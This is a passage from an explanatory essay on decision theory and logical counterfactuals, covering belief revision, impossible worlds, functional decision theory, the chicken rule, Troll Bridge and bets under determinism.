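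The agent could also refuse the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes credibility-limited revision, in which an agent accepts only inputs from a set it finds credible and otherwise keeps its old beliefs. But after refusing, the agent would still expect to take the 5 and get 5, so it would value both bills at 5 and have no reason to prefer the 10.

Two of AGM's assumptions, Extensionality and Closure, cause the breakdown, and an agent that compares impossible acts has to drop both. Suppose there is also a twenty-dollar bill, and X still outputs 5. "X outputs 10" and "X outputs 20" are both contradictions, so they are logically equivalent. By Extensionality, the agent must respond to them in the same way, so it can't discover that the twenty is worth more than the ten. If it dropped only Extensionality, Closure would still put every sentence in both results, and if it dropped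 only Closure, Extensionality would still make the two results the same.

Closure is an idealisation. Isaac Levi defended it by reading a belief set as everything the agent is *committed* to believing, whether or not it has worked it out. This is usually harmless, but here it commits the agent to a view about its own choice before it has started to deliberate. Belief bases allow finer distinctions, since according to the encyclopedia there are many inconsistent bases but only one inconsistent belief set. Other logicians have weakened the logic of belief directly. In Özgün and Berto's *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, agents don't believe all the consequences of their beliefs, and equivalent inputs can lead to different revisions. Souza's *Contração Seletiva* builds operations of belief change on worlds where logic fails. These theories allow an agent to respond differently to "X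 outputs 10" and "X outputs 20", but they don't determine what it should conclude about the money.

### Worlds where X outputs something else

An impossible world is one that breaks the laws of logic. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* defines each such world by a set of sentences that are true there, so even a tautology can be false. If there are impossible worlds where X outputs 10, imaging can again move the agent's probability to them. A conditional about such a world is a counterpossible, a conditional whose if-clause is logically impossible.

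Counterpossibles matter most to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed with artificial agents in mind. A causal decision theorist supposes that the agent performs an act, while a functional decision theorist supposes that the agent's decision algorithm outputs that act wherever anyone runs or predicts the algorithm. In Newcomb's problem this favours taking one box, because a predictor that knows the algorithm would have foreseen its output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory account of the counterpossibles they need.

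Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, argues that functional decision theorists need counterfactuals with impossible antecedents less often than they think. "The agent's algorithm outputs one-boxing" can be about whatever algorithm the agent runs in a given world. Since agents could run different algorithms, this is an ordinary possibility, and this reading already yields the recommendations that functional decision theorists want. The sentence can also be about the particular function the agent actually runs, in which case it is impossible if false. This second reading matters only for an agent that is certain which function it runs, and stays certain even while supposing that the function outputs something else. Hardly any person is in that position, though Kocurek allows that someone could get there through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. A program with access to its source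 code might well be in that position.

Wolfgang Schwarz has raised the worry that, for such an agent, imaging on the impossible breaks the rules of probability. If the agent supposes "A and not A", both A and not-A should get probability 1, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent, who may be reasoning in a deviant way, uses a different "not" from the theorist who states the rules. In the supposed situation, "A and not A" can have probability 1 in the agent's sense of "not" and probability 0 in the theorist's, so the agent's opinions still obey the rules as the theorist states them.

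Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak developed this idea into an account that does without impossible worlds. On their account, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words that express it and asking what would be true under the new interpretation. An agent wondering about the ten-dollar bill would consider an interpretation on which "X" stands for a program that outputs 10. People are used to reasoning about what words might have meant, so the account also helps explain how anyone could know that a counterpossible is true.

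Kocurek admits that the account is incomplete. Something about the context has to settle which of the many interpretations are reasonable. The agent has to count an interpretation on which X outputs 10 and the bill is worth ten dollars as closer than one on which X outputs 10 and the bill is worthless. Researchers have methods for discovering causal structure from data, but none for discovering which mathematical facts depend on which. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which orderings serve them best in typical situations, though he would prefer an account of how they *ought* to judge closeness.

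### Acts the agent has not yet ruled out

A simpler idea is to let an agent suppose anything it hasn't yet ruled out. Someone who doesn't know that 2,021 is 43 × 47 can suppose that it is prime and conclude that 4,042 has exactly four divisors. She doesn't run into a contradiction because she hasn't factorised 2,021. In the same way, an agent that hasn't finished computing its own output can consider each possible output in turn. This requires no impossible worlds, and each supposition affects only what the agent can see is connected to it.

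This is close to Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, and to the example of the man in the hotel shower, for whom material conditionals were enough. It also fits what Jessica Taylor has called "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the agent's uncertainty and the conditionals it can use while it decides.

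The conditionals stop being useful as soon as the agent knows what it will do. It then can't use them to evaluate its choice, and neither can a faster computer that has already worked out what the agent will do. The agent may also find out too early. If it proves that it will take the 5 before it has taken anything, every conditional about taking the 10 becomes true, and the original problem returns.

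Programmers can use the "chicken rule" to prevent the agent from proving that it won't take some action. Under this rule, an agent that finds such a proof immediately takes the action. If its logic is consistent, it can therefore never find one. Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem with actions they rarely take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats random exploration as the corresponding remedy. The agent occasionally takes each action at random, which gives it some experience of the consequences.

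Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore, and even then the agent may learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer may overlook a random, one-off theft, so she would learn from exploring that stealing is profitable. If she stole routinely, the interviewer would see that in her code and not hire her.

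### Changing the agent instead of the arithmetic

An agent can also keep arithmetic fixed and suppose that it runs different code. If a robot running X had taken the 10, it wouldn't have been running X. It would have found different code when it looked, and its programmers would have written something else. This supposition is logically possible, and the proof that X outputs 5 doesn't rule it out, because the supposed robot doesn't run X. In effect, the agent revises by "I take the 10" and gives up its belief about its code.

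The drawback is that supposing a different action now means supposing a different past, which can bring irrelevant changes with it. Suppose a robot has played five-and-ten a thousand times and has learned to take the 10. To evaluate the 5, it has to consider a program that takes the 5 after the same thousand rounds. Perhaps the most likely reason for anyone to write such a program is that a large bonus sometimes comes with the five-dollar bill. The robot might then take the 5 in the hope that it is such a program and will get the bonus. How strange a world is has little to do with what the bill in front of the robot is worth, so this problem remains even if, as a defender can answer, it is stranger still to imagine a money-maximising program that knowingly takes the smaller bill.

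Chris Leong's proposal in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* is to forget instead of imagining. An agent that knows everything about itself and its surroundings has only one consistent future to consider. It should therefore erase just enough information about itself to make several futures consistent, and pick the best of them. In the five-and-ten problem it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the 5 with some probability p and the 10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

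5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the 10. The agent loses nothing by forgetting that it is a maximiser, because the payoff depends only on which bill it takes. Leong regards the chicken rule and its relatives as tricks for acting as though one had forgotten.

It isn't always clear what to erase. Suppose one option leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and the other to a later choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten it prefers more money can't predict what it would choose later, so it can't value either option now. Leong proposes comparing whole plans, which include the later choices. He describes the scheme as informal, and adds that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there was no decision to make. In belief revision terms, erasing means withdrawing beliefs, and the agent again needs an ordering to determine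 which ones to withdraw.

### Troll Bridge

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectation for an act should equal its conditional expectation. Evidential decision theorists hold this view, but most causal decision theorists would dislike it. He claims that if the two expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss.

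He supports this with a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, where the small box holds $1 and the large one holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. The agent gets $10 whenever it takes only the large box and $1 whenever it takes both. An agent with the usual causal counterfactuals still believes, after each $10, that it would have got $11 by taking both. Since it didn't take both, nothing it sees ever contradicts this. Demski calls this a failure to learn. A causal decision theorist would say there was nothing to learn, because the $10 was already in the box.

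Demski also presents the most serious difficulty for his own conclusion. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, specifically if the agent's logic is inconsistent. This agent is better designed than the one that took the 5. It looks for every payoff it can prove for each act and performs the act with the highest, so it has no trouble with five-and-ten. But it can reason as follows.

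1. Suppose I cross, even though I can prove "if I cross, I get −10".
2. By my program, I cross only if I have also proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. Since I do cross, my logic then proves that −10 equals one of those numbers, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

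The agent wades. A purely proof-based agent has some excuse for this, because by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong.

An agent that weighs probabilities can fail in a similar way, without the same excuse. Suppose it chooses by conditional expectation and follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. It therefore refuses to cross, even if a safe crossing is worth 10 units and an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a unit. A learning agent might cross for years, then stop when it finds the proof. The chicken rule protects agents from other spurious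 proofs, but it makes them vulnerable to this one.

Sam Eisenstat found the result behind the story. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a bare mathematical version, which challenges the idea that proof length can distinguish real counterfactuals from spurious ones.

One commenter argues that the agent isn't confused and is right to stay off the bridge, because to cross, it would have had to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The reply in the discussion compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads without assuming that she would be mad to play it. Otherwise she could avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it.

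The proof fails if the agent doesn't compute its counterfactual expectations from what it can prove. It can then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect 10 from crossing, so it may cross for a good reason and step 2 no longer holds. Demski wants to combine this with his argument about bets, so that the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in every situation the agent really meets but may differ inside a hypothetical like the one in step 1. If both are 10 at the bridge, the agent crosses, the troll does nothing, and the two expectations never differ in practice. Demski says he has not constructed a theory with this property, so the proposal is so far only a specification for a theory of counterfactuals.

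### If the past settles the choice

People don't know their own source code, but if the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together rule out any act they won't perform. This conflict is less severe than a contradiction with arithmetic, because either the past or the laws could have been different. It becomes a problem when the agent has to bet on the past or on the laws, as in the pair of bets that Gallow adapted from Arif Ahmed.

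Kment discusses a case of Ahmed's where the agent decides whether to raise its arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that the agent would not. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent is certain of determinism, it knows that raising its arm will cost it $1 and that keeping it down will earn it $1. It should keep it down. But on the usual account of counterfactuals, the past would have been the same whatever the agent did, and a small miracle would have made the difference. The probability of P, say q, is then the same for both acts:

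raise: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

don't raise: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising the arm is $9 better for every value of q. An account that kept the laws and changed the past would get this case right, but it would get Kment's matching bet about the laws wrong.

McNamara discusses a simpler choice, between a bet that pays $1 if a certain deterministic theory of the laws is true and a bet that pays $1 if it is false. The agent is almost certain that the theory is true. But by the same reasoning as with Gallow's bets, the second bet comes out at least as good as the first, so the agent may take it.

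McNamara wants to keep causal decision theory and attributes the problem to neglect of the fact that the truth of counterfactuals depends on context. He borrows Frank Jackson's example of Fred, who stood at the edge of a roof and then stepped back. It seems true that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. But someone may answer that Fred isn't suicidal, so he would have jumped only with a net below him and would have lived. Each remark is fine in its own context, because the standard for which worlds are closest differs between them. McNamara builds this kind of shift into the theory and shows that it then gives the right answers about the bets. Causal decision theorists already needed to exclude contexts like the one with the net, so they have reason to accept that context matters. But closeness then depends on context, which is yet another thing that the formal theory of minimal change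 leaves open.

Kment instead changes the decision rule, so that the agent evaluates each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts its decision doesn't affect. This amounts to evidential decision theory if the agent is sure that those facts determine what it will do, and to causal decision theory if it is sure that they don't. An agent that is unsure takes a weighted average of the two. In Ahmed's case, the agent keeps its arm down. Kment has to give up the general form of a principle that many causal theorists regard as central to their view, namely that one shouldn't choose an act if another would be better whatever the unaffected facts are. As a result, he disagrees with orthodox causal theorists about some versions of Newcomb's problem.

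Kment's rule suits a person who believes in determinism but doesn't know what the past has determined. It doesn't help the program in the five-and-ten problem. Arithmetic is among the facts that the program's decision doesn't affect, and the program has proved from it that X outputs 5. The program would contradict its own proof if it assumed that outputting 10 is compatible with arithmetic. It can't condition on outputting 10 either, because it gives that output a probability of zero and would have to divide by it.
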